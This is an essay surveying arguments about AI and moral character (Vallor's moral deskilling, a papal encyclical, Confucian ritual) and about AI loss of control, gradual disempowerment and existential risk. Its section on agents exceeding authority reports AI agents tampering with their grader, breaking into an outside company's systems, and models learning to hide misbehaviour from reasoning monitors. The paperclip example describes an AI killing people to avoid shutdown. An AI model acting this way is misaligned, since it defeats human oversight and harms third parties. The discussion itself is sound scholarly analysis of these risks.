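*Moral deskilling*, the loss of practical moral judgment when people no longer exercise it, extends an older idea about deskilling in factories. When automated machine tools took over machinists' work, the machinists' skills lost much of their value. Vallor points out that people regret the loss of a craft even when the factory's goods are just as useful, because they think it good that humans can make such things. She believes that moral skills are far more valuable in themselves than an artisan's skills are.

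Her first example was war. Ideals such as courage, honour and compassion restrain soldiers, and without them an army would be hard to tell from a band of mercenaries. If machines find and attack the targets, soldiers get less practice in deciding when not to fire. Vallor warned that the risk would remain even with a human "on the loop", supervising a system that acts by itself. Boyd describes a comparable problem with Maven, an American system that helps select targets. A human approves each strike, but news reports suggest that this person has far too little time to check the system's information. If so, judgment has moved from a person to a machine. This doesn't show that the officers have become worse judges, which might take years to find out.

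Vallor calls the effect of any particular technology an empirical question, and she doesn't claim that automation always deskills people. Computers freed many office workers from filing and copying and gave them harder work. She also recalls fears in the 1920s that the telephone would leave everyone isolated. Green, in *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling*, applies her idea of moral deskilling to machines that make decisions for us, and expects people to lose skill at moral decisions unless they work to keep it. He traces the idea to a paper she published in 2015, whose title also mentions moral "upskilling". Vallor accepts, for instance, robots that take over exhausting tasks so that nurses are free to care for their patients, but she objects to robots that would take over the caring.

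Vallor's later work is less nostalgic. Raicu, in *Virtue Ethics on the Cusp of Virtual Reality*, reports a talk in which Vallor said that the ways people use technology "have always shaped our affordances for moral life", meaning their opportunities to act well or badly. If so, character has never formed without the influence of tools. She also thinks the old virtues need additions. As *Shannon Vallor's Technomoral Virtues* summarises her view, technology has extended the reach of people's decisions beyond anything traditional moral wisdom prepared them for. So she could not recommend simply rejecting human-like AI, as Conti does. For an event at the University of Oslo, she asked whether ethical AI should aim at machines that are humane towards us or at machines that help us become more humane. A perfectly courteous assistant might treat people humanely without helping them become more humane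 themselves.

AI is too new for anyone to have followed its users for decades, so the *TWCF Project Description*, a research plan from the Australian National University, proposes to examine the theory through philosophical analysis and the factual claims through experiments in social psychology. One argument it sets out is that people develop the skill of moral judgment *only* through practical experience. "Only" makes that premise stronger than it needs to be. People also seem to learn moral judgment from novels, gossip and watching their parents, and the more they learn in these ways, the less they lose when a machine takes over some of the practice.

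### The council's assumptions

The American Enterprise Institute's council has nineteen members, including Green. It is modeled on the President's Council on Bioethics, whose first leader, Leon Kass, argued against human cloning by appealing to "the wisdom of repugnance". Boyd likewise starts from stories that make people uneasy. He treats this unease as a reason to stop and think, but concedes that such feelings "may provoke more than they prove".

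Boyd states four assumptions besides the one that people become what they repeatedly do. First, humans are "rational and dependent animals", so they achieve autonomy through relationships. (MacIntyre wrote a book called *Dependent Rational Animals*.) Second, a person needs some vision of the good to act well, though Boyd does not say which. Third, he rejects the hope of merging humans with machines. Fourth, when a whole culture adopts a technology, the habits it brings can become a second nature so deep that people hardly notice them.

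That last assumption makes unease more valuable because, if it is right, the feeling will fade while the harm continues. It also makes the council's method hard to check. Many people once found test-tube babies repugnant, and few do now. They may have learned that they were wrong, or they may have got used to something bad, and the fading of the feeling fits both explanations equally well. To tell which is right, one would have to study the people affected, for example by checking whether those who grew up with AI companions can keep friends.

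### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Pope Leo XIV has made a related argument to a much larger audience. His encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". He signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical on industrial workers that founded modern Catholic social teaching. The date suggests that he sees AI as a question of how society is organized as well as of private virtue.

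Leo takes up the "technocratic paradigm", a phrase Pope Francis used in *Laudato Si'* (2015) for the habit of treating the world, including people, as material to measure and control. Someone with this habit sees an old man who needs washing as a task, and welcomes any machine that does it faster. Leo therefore holds that the danger of AI goes beyond misuse. Even if a family uses a washing robot properly and it washes the old man well, they may come to think of his needs as a problem they have solved.

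Leo also treats care as something people learn by doing. A daughter who bathes her father learns how to be gentle with a proud man who hates needing help, which she could hardly learn from a book. It would be monstrous to leave a man unwashed for the sake of his daughter's education, but Leo's point doesn't require withholding help. Robots could lift the father into the bath and leave the rest to her, much as Vallor recommends for nurses. It is harder to say whether a daughter with a job and two children would stay if the robot could do the rest as well.

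Leo thinks a more moral AI is not enough if a few people decide what its morality is. His reason is partly political, since it matters whose values companies build into their models. But a more moral AI, such as a robot that tells the daughter to visit, would also not solve the problem of formation. A man who visits his mother because his phone reminds him to is doing the right thing, but Aristotle would ask whether he would go without the reminder.

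The encyclical's fourth chapter applies the concern to truth, schools, work and dependence. On Aristotle's account, schools and workplaces are the right places to look, because people spend most of their habit-forming hours there. Individuals therefore cannot fix the problem on their own, since they do not choose how their school teaches or what software their employer buys.

### A Confucian account

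Confucians reached similar conclusions about practice without any of this theology. Their central idea here is *li*, usually translated as "ritual", which covers funerals and sacrifices but also how to receive a guest, what to wear and how to stand. Li sets out how people should behave in their roles, such as daughter, host or official. Confucians see living up to these roles as a large part of what makes someone fully a person, so they don't think a person exists first and takes on roles later.

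Xunzi, writing in the third century BC, explained how ritual (*li*) forms people. It "cuts off what is too long and extends what is too short", so that someone who grieves too wildly learns restraint and someone who feels too little learns to feel more. Someone who bows to her elders every day may not respect them at first, but the bowing can teach her to. In *Why Confucianism Matters in Ethics of Technology*, Wong distinguishes three functions of *li*: it communicates, it forms character, and it has a beauty of its own.

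Aristotle, Leo and the Confucians agree that character comes from repeated action, and they would all worry about a robot that took over the care of old people. But a Confucian would find Vallor's diagnosis too focused on the individual. She asks whether each nurse gets enough chances to practise. A Confucian also asks whether the community still thinks sitting with a dying man matters. If it doesn't, a nurse could have plenty of time to sit with him but not understand why she should. She also can't keep up a ritual alone, just as one person can't keep up the custom of shaking hands.

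The Confucian account is also more favorable to machines. *Images, Moral Feelings, and Rites* recovers an early Confucian idea that makers can embed rites in the objects people use. Modern designers could do the same. Kristina Niedderer has suggested a mobile phone that shouts back at anyone who talks too loudly in public. The philosopher JeeLoo Liu goes further, proposing rules for Confucian robots. One rule requires robots to help people improve morally and to refuse to help with projects that bring out the worst in people. But someone would have to tell the robot what counts as the worst, and Leo does not want a few people to have that power.

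Boyd lets his readers decide what a good life is, whereas li prescribes one in detail, down to a son's posture. That detail makes li more useful to a designer, but less suited to a country whose citizens disagree about how to live. Li has also given fathers authority over sons and husbands authority over wives, so Confucians have to explain which rituals are worth keeping. Rituals also change more slowly than AI does. Confucians can reply that people have revised their rituals before, and that other moral standards would also struggle to keep up with AI.

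### Which tasks form character

The Spectator's *The real threat of AI is spiritual* (2025) warns that people suffer "a kind of spiritual death as we outsource more and more to the machine". The warning is presumably not meant literally, since it would then apply even to dishwashers, and the same article welcomes AI that makes medical breakthroughs and might end deaths on the road. But everyone who makes this argument should explain which tasks people can safely give up.

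MacIntyre counted architecture and farming as practices, but not bricklaying or planting turnips. By this test, a farmer could let a machine plant the turnips so long as she still decided how to look after the land. The distinction seems too sharp, though, because a bricklayer learns to take care over work that the plaster will cover, and Boyd thinks that the skilled trades form character especially well.

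Confucius gives a better test in the *Analects*. Ritual called for a linen cap, but people had begun to wear silk, which was thriftier, and he was content to do the same. Ritual also called for bowing before climbing the steps to the hall, but people had begun to bow at the top. He thought this arrogant and went on bowing at the bottom, though it set him against everyone else. Both changes saved trouble, but the second also removed the part of the act that expressed respect. One can similarly ask of any task whether the effort includes paying attention to someone or making up one's own mind, as it does in writing a condolence letter but not in filing most expense claims.

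The answer also depends on who does the task. A pastor can hand over the parish accounts and lose nothing, but a new treasurer may be learning from them to be scrupulous with other people's money. Boyd cites Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, who worries that people are turning from collaborators who shape the work into "supplicants who receive the output". Somebody still has to check that output, and people learn to check legal research or computer code mainly by doing a lot of it. This makes beginners the hardest case, because they may need to do the work that experts find tedious in order to become experts themselves.

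Defenders of the moral case seldom mention that repetition can also make people worse. A clerk who spends all day writing letters that refuse sick people's insurance claims may learn not to think about those people. Boyd recounts that in the 1970s MacIntyre described a "plastic flowers syndrome", in which a bureaucracy covers its impersonality with imitations of a personal touch, like the same cheap bouquet in every room of a huge hospital. Employees had to perform these gestures, and doing so shaped their character too. If people become what they repeatedly do, then taking such work away from them should count in AI's favour. Critics therefore need to show that AI takes over more good practice than bad, and nobody seems to have tried to count how much of each it replaces.

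### Practising on a machine

A skill needs practice and useful feedback, and a machine can offer both. Boyd mentions Noora, a Stanford chatbot that teaches people with autism how to respond to others and that its designers intend as an addition to human help. A new manager could similarly rehearse a dismissal with a chatbot, and no one would be upset if she did it clumsily. Confucians have less reason than most to call this fake, because the historian Michael Puett interprets ritual itself as an "as if" space, where people act out an ideal version of their relationships and so train their feelings for the real ones.

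Rehearsing with a chatbot teaches the manager what to say, but not how to say it to someone who has a mortgage and is starting to cry. Being frank with a chatbot takes little courage, because she doesn't risk losing a friend. The feedback may also be bad, since many AI systems tend to agree with and flatter their users. A tutor that always praised her tact would make her worse at these conversations and more confident in her ability.

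The fairest test of such a tool is whether its users later get along better with other people. Boyd thinks most social AI would fail it. He recounts a conversation between Celeste, a 66-year-old who has divorced twice, and her son Ernie about her boyfriend Max, who is ChatGPT. She likes not having to pick up his socks. When Ernie says that couples grow by working through disagreements, she accepts this as a reason to keep chatbots from children, but thinks Max is perfect for someone as old and lonely as she is. It's hard to tell her she is wrong. The argument that AI weakens the formation of character is strongest for people whose character is still mostly unformed.

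### Does it matter what machines understand?

Many people who make the moral case also insist that AI doesn't really think. In 2024 the philosopher Sasha Mudd asked readers of Prospect whether they should want to live in a fully automated world, supposing we could get there without harm or disruption. She gave two reasons for doubt. The first was that human intelligence differs in kind from AI, because humans seek explanations while the AI of the time found patterns in data. The second was that people acquire patience, tolerance and self-criticism through the work of learning, whatever they do with the knowledge afterwards.

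The second reason does not depend on the first. Suppose the busy pastor had got his sermons from a curate who understood and believed every word. The pastor would still have missed the week of thinking about his congregation. Rich people have long had secretaries write their letters of condolence, and nobody thinks that having a conscious writer made the practice good for them. The second reason's independence helps the moral case, because predictions about what AI will never manage have often been wrong. A defender of that case can grant that AI will understand everything and argue that this makes the danger worse, since people will then hand over more to it.

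The complaint about false intimacy is different because it depends on Boyd's claim that chatbots mimic empathy but cannot enter into another person's inner life. His talk of plastic flowers depends on the same claim. If a machine could care about Celeste, her love for it might still be unwise, but the machine would no longer only seem to answer her.

Some Confucians would put less weight on the inner life. *Confucius, Ritual, and Shared Moral Agency* (Chan 2026) defends the central insight of Herbert Fingarette, an American philosopher who read the *Analects* as grounding ethics in ritual between people more than in private deliberation or free will. On this view, two people who shake hands honour each other whatever they are thinking, so the chatbot's lack of an inner life is not enough reason to dismiss it. A Confucian would more likely object that Max holds no place in the family. He cannot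 mourn Celeste's parents with her or sit with Ernie at her funeral, and she turns him off when she doesn't want to deal with him.

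## Loss of control as the greater danger, sudden or gradual

The political and moral cases against AI both rest on the assumption that people will survive it and stay in charge of it. Many AI safety researchers don't take this for granted. They worry more about loss of control, in which humans can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems, and about physical harm that could end the human species. Others think people could lose control gradually, with cultural decline as part of the process.

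### Survival comes first

The simplest argument for putting survival first is that traditions need living people. Anyone who loves churches, juries or chess clubs therefore has reason to ask whether anybody will be left to run them. Traditions can also come back from near ruin, but nobody could revive them after human extinction. Hebrew went well over a thousand years without native speakers and is now the everyday language of millions, because throughout that time some people could still read it.

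In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, the philosopher Leonard Dung concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, perhaps by killing everyone. He reasons that AI powerful enough to do this can be built, and that companies and countries will build it because each has an incentive to and they struggle to coordinate. Making such AI pursue its designers' goals looks like a hard technical problem, so some of it will probably pursue other goals. Taking power from humans would help with many of those goals, so it will try. Someone who gave each of these four steps an 80 per cent chance, assuming the steps before it, would put the chance that all four hold at about 41 per cent.

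Dung's third step matters most here because it denies the cultural critics' assumption that AI can be guaranteed safe. Conti expects moral harm even from safe AI, but if nobody can guarantee safety, Conti is describing the dangers of a world we may never reach.

One can argue for caution without thinking catastrophe is likely. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, note that most experts who warn of extinction call the probability unclear, not high. They cite a survey from August 2022, before ChatGPT was released, in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They appeal to the precautionary principle, which tells governments not to wait for scientific certainty when delay could bring serious and irreversible harm. They argue that this principle, combined with the human right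 to life, obliges states to regulate AI now. A traditionalist who believed that AI would permanently destroy moral traditions could also appeal to the precautionary principle, but not to the right to life, which doesn't protect traditions.

Survival comes first, but that doesn't mean a society should put all its effort into preventing loss of control. People need food before they can have friends, but a well-fed country doesn't spend all its effort on farming. The argument from survival also needs an estimate of how likely the harm is, as does the claim that moral erosion is the deepest risk. And survival may depend on culture, because keeping powerful AI under control takes engineers who report bad test results, legislators who read what they vote on, and voters who punish recklessness. If AI weakens those habits first, catastrophe becomes more likely.

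### Agents that exceed their authority

Recent evidence makes it harder to assume that AI will work as intended. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a 2026 OpenAI test of the abilities of its AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. Roughly 1,200 agents took part, and much of their activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 helped break into the production systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models.

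An earlier experiment, which Lo and Zhao also cite, suggests that such behaviour may be hard to train away. Researchers penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour and continued it. A company that did this by accident could wrongly conclude from its records that its models had improved.

None of this comes close to extinction. The agents' activity centred on a grading system, and people found out what they had done. But technically successful AI, by definition, stays within human control. The pastor's chatbot did and these agents did not, even though a leading AI company was running the test. Unlike the harms that Tocqueville and Boyd worry about, the incident was also easy to recognise as a harm, because an intrusion leaves a victim who complains and logs that investigators can read, while ten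 years of AI-written sermons leave no such evidence.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The philosophers who popularised the term "existential risk" defined it more broadly than the risk of extinction, which is what many people take it to mean. Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition covers the early extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and also "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) follows Toby Ord in counting any outcome from which humanity's potential to thrive could never recover. A permanently ruined civilisation would meet both definitions even if billions of healthy people lived in it.

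A permanent soft despotism could therefore be an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and even prosperous but have lost any real influence over where their civilisation is going. This counts as permanent disempowerment only if they also have no realistic means of regaining that influence, whatever authority they still have in law.

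Most of what the cultural critics describe would not meet the second condition. Tocqueville recommended remedies, so he evidently thought a people could avoid or resist the mild despotism he feared. A generation of pastors who can't write sermons would be a loss, but their successors could learn again from books and from each other. The definitions are also open to interpretation, because "desirable" and "thrive" mean different things to a Confucian and a libertarian, who might disagree about whether the same future was ruined.

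People who use these broad definitions still talk a lot about sudden takeovers, which may seem odd. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord as defining catastrophe as "a single decisive event". She calls this the *decisive* hypothesis, and its best-known illustration is Bostrom's machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It kills people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful material. Her alternative is an *accumulative* hypothesis, in which smaller harms build up and interact until society is so fragile that a modest shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Carbon dioxide emissions also do their harm by accumulating, since each tonne does almost nothing by itself.

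In her example, set in 2040, forged videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids. Small laboratories design pathogens with AI. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have appeared. People could survive any one of these problems, but the problems make each other worse, as when a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance.

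Kasirzadeh's account connects the concerns of two groups who often fail to engage with each other's arguments. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, distinguished his own fears from the ethical concerns of the researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, enough of the problems that concern Gebru could together produce the kind that Hinton fears. Her account differs from the cultural argument in three ways. Much of the damage in her scenario comes from criminals, terrorists and insecure devices, so it involves misuse of AI. Her scenario also ends in a crash, whereas the critics of successful AI fear a society that keeps running smoothly. And she analyses the economy, politics and the military, and mostly leaves culture aside.

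### Gradual disempowerment

The theory of gradual disempowerment, or slow loss of human influence, is much closer to the cultural argument. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* as an alternative to stories of sudden takeover. In their account, humans could lose influence without any AI plotting against them or any single change looking like a disaster.

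The argument starts with why large institutions serve people at all. One reason is that people deliberately control them, by voting and choosing what to buy. The other is that institutions can't function without people. A mill owner who despises his workers still has to pay them enough to turn up, and a king who wants soldiers can't let every village starve. Much of the decency of ordinary life may rest on needs like these, which don't require anyone to be virtuous.

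AI then offers a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost every role, including work, decisions, art and companionship. Firms that refuse the substitute lose business to firms that accept it. As people become less needed, there is less pressure to treat them well. They lose their wages and their part in deciding what the economy produces. The state can get revenue and security without them, a situation Conti compares to the resource curse. Its bureaucracy may become very effective while paying little attention to what citizens want. Culture also changes as machines come to make most of what people read, watch and talk to.

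Each of these changes speeds up the others. Suppose a company with almost no employees wants a law that weakens limits on automation. It has money for lobbying, and the voters who might object have lost the wages that once let them fund a union. Much of the commentary they read comes from AI systems and treats automation as inevitable. The law passes, more people lose their jobs, and the next such law is easier to pass. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a loss of influence that people could not reverse in practice, which would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense.

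So far this argument, like Conti's, is about bargaining power. Two later papers connect it to AI's effects on its users. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) starts with institutions that regard human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and so hand more decisions to AI. People who no longer make decisions lose the capacity to make them, and then can't effectively contest what the AI decides, even though they can still vote. In this account, moral deskilling is one of the steps by which people lose control.

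*Who's in Charge?* (2026) starts with individual users. People will probably have to compete with human-AI teams before they have to compete with independent AI agents. If those teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects human values less well than unaided people's work would, important work will drift away from those values even though every team still includes a human. Elena, the Cosmos Institute's fictional journalist, would be on such a team.

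### Why ruinous cultures used to die out

The theory's account of culture is its most original part and the most important to the argument about moral foundations. It holds that culture evolves. People copy songs, manners and beliefs from one another, and whatever they copy most becomes common, whether or not it benefits them. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for centuries, although it crippled the girls, because a family that refused risked being unable to marry them off.

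The harm a custom could do was limited, however, because it needed people to carry it on. A culture that killed its members, or persuaded them not to work or have children, ran out of members, and neighbours with more practical habits outgrew or conquered it. The Shakers, an American sect, were celibate and could grow only by taking in converts and orphans. They had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have only a handful today, even though visitors admired their honesty and bought their furniture. This limit kept cultures within the range that left people alive and productive, but it still allowed cruel customs such as foot-binding.

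AI could remove this limit. If machines write the sermons, make the films and do the farm work, a doctrine no longer loses its preachers when its followers dwindle, and a nation that adopts it no longer falls behind its neighbours. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes critical of the theory that became a focus of the debate, concedes that an ideology in favour of human death or passivity would be much more likely to flourish in such a world.

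Culture can also damage the other systems. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people govern the economy and the state with values they get from culture, so a corrupted culture leads to bad politics, then to bad regulation, then to faster adoption of AI, which corrupts the culture further. This resembles Böckenförde's dictum that a liberal state depends on preconditions it can't guarantee. The paper overstates its evidence, though. It says that social media recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust across whole societies, but the work it cites for this is from 2014, too early to show most of it.

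The old limit also usually took generations to work, through famine, conquest and childlessness, and its disappearance might take just as long to matter. People have quicker ways of getting rid of bad ideas. They get bored with them, argue against them, and notice when a relative becomes miserable after joining a group. One of the main disagreements about the theory is whether these would be enough without the old limit.

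### How much protection dependence gives

The theory assumes that being needed protects people. The novelist Samuel Butler thought so too, suggesting in 1863 that machines would treat us kindly because they depended on us. Lo and Zhao test the idea with a mathematical model and find it only partly right.

In one hypothetical scenario, lineages of AI systems share the same software and infrastructure, and spread when people deploy more copies. Some systems in a lineage use part of their resources to help humans, while others use everything they have to make more copies of themselves. Helping humans in general gives a lineage no advantage over its rivals, because they benefit just as much from a thriving human population. But systems that share software can also fail together, and people's choices about which ones to restore then affect which ones continue.

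To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that in four generations out of five, each self-directed system leaves three copies and each helpful one leaves two. In the fifth, a shared failure strikes, and humans restore only the helpful ones, one for one. If *f* is the share that are helpful, the lineage's long-run growth rate is 0.8 log(3 − *f*) + 0.2 log(*f*). With no helpful systems, the lineage grows fastest at first but dies out at the first failure. Its long-run growth is highest when *f* is 0.6. If half the self-directed systems could recover without human help, the best value of *f* would drop to zero, and natural selection would no longer favour helping people.

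In the full model, people benefit from being needed only if they can tell helpful systems from the others, and only while the systems can't restore themselves well enough. Both conditions can weaken. A growing AI population leaves less of the limited human help for each system. Checking which systems deserve help takes effort, while everyone shares the benefit, so people are tempted to leave the checking to others. Selection may also favour some helpfulness, but less than humans need to survive. But AI that can't restore itself at all declines along with the people it depends on, so in the model it cannot drive them to extinction.

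This supports Kulveit and colleagues' argument, with one amendment. An employer's need for labour helps workers most when they can leave a bad employer for a better one, and people who depend on AI for everything may find it hard to withhold support from any of it. The model is still a set of equations based on assumptions its makers chose. It measures human welfare by population growth, so it can show when people would survive but not whether they would still govern themselves.

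### Who would still have power?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that wages may disappear, but argues that humans as a whole would not lose their power. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the people who own them, and if they earn something, governments can tax it. A few people would probably become immensely powerful. The piece offers a guess that a future in which *everyone* loses power, even though engineers have solved alignment, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

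This is little comfort to someone who cares about ordered liberty. A country where forty people own everything and the rest live on what those forty choose to give has lost self-government, whatever one calls it. But the distinction matters for policy, because if the danger is a small elite, citizens need antitrust law and limits on executive power more than they need to keep humans in jobs.

Defenders of the theory answer that ownership protects people only while the state enforces it. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a woman who lives entirely on dividends has nothing to fall back on if the government stops protecting them. They also point out that people can keep their titles after losing their power. Britain's tax office still collects money in the name of His Majesty, who has no say over the rates. The Crown is an awkward example, however, because its loss of power looks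 less like gradual drift than like the sudden takeover that the theory was meant to replace. Parliament fought a war against Charles I and executed him, and some later kings gave way with that in mind.

The critic argues that humans would still be the customers for culture. People ruined by AI entertainment would, in the critic's view, visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy those who were flourishing. But customers' tastes also come from culture. A boy who grows up with an AI companion may come to want what such companions provide, and see nothing in his life to correct. Human ownership of the companies wouldn't necessarily help him, since human owners already fund plenty of clickbait that they would never read themselves.

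### Would people let it happen?

Slow dangers give people time to respond. The critic thinks it may be best to put off most of the work until the problem is easier to see, and expects capable AI to help solve it. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička goes further and doubts that the process would ever run as smoothly as the theory supposes. Jedlička complains that Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, so society slides towards catastrophe and almost nobody fights back. Real societies interpret what is happening to them, form movements, split and sometimes reverse course.

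Jedlička adds that people react to what they expect as well as to what happens. Customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail, even if it was sound. Similarly, fear of what AI is about to do could cause a major social upheaval before AI does it, which he calls a *social singularity*. The voters of Festus reacted this way on a small scale when they voted out their council over a data centre.

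This is a serious criticism of any forecast that extends present trends in a straight line, but it doesn't refute the theory. Resistance succeeds when the people resisting have something to withhold, as the strikers for the eight-hour day did, and AI would take that advantage away. If the theory is right, the timing of resistance matters a good deal, because protest may no longer work by the time the danger is obvious. Jedlička doesn't promise a happy ending either, since conflict makes more futures possible and some of them are worse than the slide he objects to.

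Another objection is that gradual disempowerment requires an odd kind of AI, one obedient enough not to seize power that still serves people badly for decades. The critic who raises it doubts this would last, because people would set millions of fast and capable AI systems to work on the flaw. But AI can obey one party and still harm others. A ministry's AI that is loyal to the ministry, and not to any official or citizen, might protect the ministry's budget and procedures against anyone who tried to change them.

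The critic also asks why handing decisions to well-aligned AI would be bad, given how selfish and incompetent humans are, and compares human rule in such a world to letting a ten-year-old make the big decisions. Tocqueville's warning about perpetual childhood and Mill's case against the good despot both apply here. Improving the AI would not resolve either objection, because both hold even when the ruler governs well.

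### A loyal assistant for everyone

Several critics think the whole problem would disappear if each person had a truthful AI assistant that acted only for them. If a city let software decide on building permits, hardly anyone would have time to read the thousands of decisions, but a resident's assistant could read them all and warn her that the rules had begun to favour one developer. It could also find two hundred neighbours who mind as much as she does, which would help overcome the isolation Tocqueville described among citizens.

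In the discussion under *Gradual Disempowerment*, the post that introduced the theory on the online forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes explains why this might not work. He proposes a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which holds that an assistant that satisfies unwise people's preferences won't supply the wisdom they lack. People's wishes conflict, especially their wishes for now and for later. A person may want to be safe in twenty years but also not want to think about it, quarrel with friends, or question their religion. An assistant that respects the second set of wishes has done what the person asked, even if that person ends up miserable or dead.

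A company could build an assistant that gave more weight to its users' considered, long-term wishes. But then the wisdom would come from the company, and the assistant would be changing its users by design. Byrnes presents a hopeful and a gloomy view of this and doesn't decide between them. Another participant argues that even if only one person in a hundred listened properly to such advice, humanity would lose most, but not all, of its influence over the future. He says people differ in how much that would upset them.

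Loyal assistants are one of the better ideas in this debate and would probably help a great deal. They would not work by themselves, however, because people can ignore even excellent advisers, as kings and presidents often have. The resident with the building permits has to want to know, believe an unwelcome answer, and give up an evening to go to the meeting. Conti and Boyd fear that AI will weaken these parts of civic character.

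### Miller at the National Conservatism Conference

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor, has tried to persuade traditionalists that AI could cause human extinction. In September 2025 he spoke at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington, whose roughly 1,200 attendees included senators and Trump administration officials. He posted the full text on LessWrong, with his reasons for giving the talk, in *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (Miller, 2025). He wrote that people who work in AI safety advocacy mostly lean left and were ignoring possible allies while Republicans controlled the government.

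He told the conference that superintelligence would ruin survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He put the chance that it would doom humanity at well over 50 per cent. But he had noticed that many people find extinction too speculative or distant to care about, so he spent most of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived and the AI industry got its best case.

In that best case, AI tutors would teach children the values of the San Francisco Bay Area. Families would live on welfare payments, and no husband would be a breadwinner. Young people used to a perfect artificial partner would find no human worth marrying. Miller compared AI systems to immigrants who would never assimilate, and called superintelligence a "sand-god" because the silicon in computer chips comes from sand. He does not object to all AI in private life, and he advises a company that uses it to match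 people who want to marry.

Miller wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. He answered the worry that China would build it anyway by saying that two rivals who see that they are racing towards the same cliff can easily agree to stop. This works only if both see the danger. A government that expected to control its own superintelligence and gain from it would have good reason to keep going.

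Miller's talk lost him some support among the people he hoped to help. Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong reader, liked the idea of appealing to conservatives' own values, but thought much of the talk demonised everyone connected with AI, including safety researchers. Miller replied that laws and treaties would not be enough and that moral stigma was the main tool available. He added that companies often use technical safety work as cover while they push ahead.

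Miller's alliance would be harder to hold together if engineers proved that a particular superintelligence would never harm or disobey anyone. Listeners he had persuaded about extinction would lose their main reason to oppose it. Those who had joined because of marriage and religion would still object as much as before, and might object more, since people would then trust the machine with everything.

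## The case that free societies will adapt or benefit

Many liberals doubt that a free society is as fragile as these critics fear. Some think good rules can govern people of poor character, so a decline in virtue would matter less than Burke supposed. Others expect AI to make people richer and governments fairer, or to spread slowly enough for customs and laws to keep up. Still others worry more about what a government might do in the name of protecting people from AI than about AI itself.

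### A state for devils

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant replied to the claim that only angels could live in a republic. He thought that even a nation of devils could set up a state, so long as they had understanding. Each devil wants laws to protect him but secretly wants to be exempt from them. The constitution therefore has to set their selfish aims against each other, so that they behave in public as if they had no such aims. For example, devils who cheat on their taxes might all vote for an inspector to catch the others, and so end up with one who catches them all. Kant also expected a good constitution to improve a people's morals, rather than the other way around, as Burke assumed.

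James Madison had already defended the US Constitution in similar terms in *The Federalist*, the newspaper essays that he, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay wrote in 1787 and 1788 to win support for it. In the fifty-first essay, Madison observed that if men were angels, they would need no government. Since they are not, he argued, each branch of government needs the power to resist the others, and its officials need a personal motive to do so. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. A senator who blocks a president's grab for power may care only about his own importance, but he still protects the public.

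According to this reply, a free society does not depend on moral resources its government cannot produce by force, so the first premise of the argument against AI is false. Someone who argues this way can concede that people might let chatbots write their sermons and condolence letters, and become shallower and less kind. These people could remain free because courts and elections could still stop anyone from dominating them.

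Madison himself did not go that far. Critics of the Constitution feared that a House of Representatives with only sixty-five members would betray the people. Madison replied in Federalist No. 55 that they took too dark a view of human nature. He thought people were bad enough to need watching but also had qualities that deserved trust, and that republican government "presupposes the existence of these qualities in a higher degree than any other form." If the critics were right, he argued, only despotism could stop people from destroying one another.

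The two essays are consistent if rules reduce a republic's need for virtue but don't eliminate it. A constitution can appoint one official to watch another, but if each catches the other cheating, both may be better off keeping quiet, so at some point somebody has to report the cheating because it is wrong.

Kant's condition that the devils have understanding is also a problem for this reply. They have to know their own interests and notice threats to them, and critics of AI fear that people will lose this ability along with their virtue. Kant expressed a similar fear in his 1784 essay on enlightenment, where he blamed laziness and cowardice for people's willingness to let others think for them. His examples were relying on a book for understanding, a pastor for conscience and a doctor for diet, and people could rely on a chatbot for all three.

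Madison's checks and balances depend on officials who judge independently. If a committee's staff and the agency they oversee both ask the same AI model what the law allows, neither may notice a mistake they share. Defenders of the institutional reply would have to show that checks and balances still work when officials as well as voters have stopped using their own judgment. Past constitutions can't settle this, because every one that lasted had at least some conscientious people running it.

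### Gentle commerce

Kant believed that the spirit of commerce would sooner or later take hold of every nation and discourage war. Many eighteenth-century writers went further and held that trade improves people, a view historians call the *doux commerce*, or "gentle commerce", thesis. In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu called it almost a general rule that commerce and gentle manners go together. A merchant who wants to sell cloth to both Catholics and Protestants has to be civil to both, and over time he may stop disliking either group.

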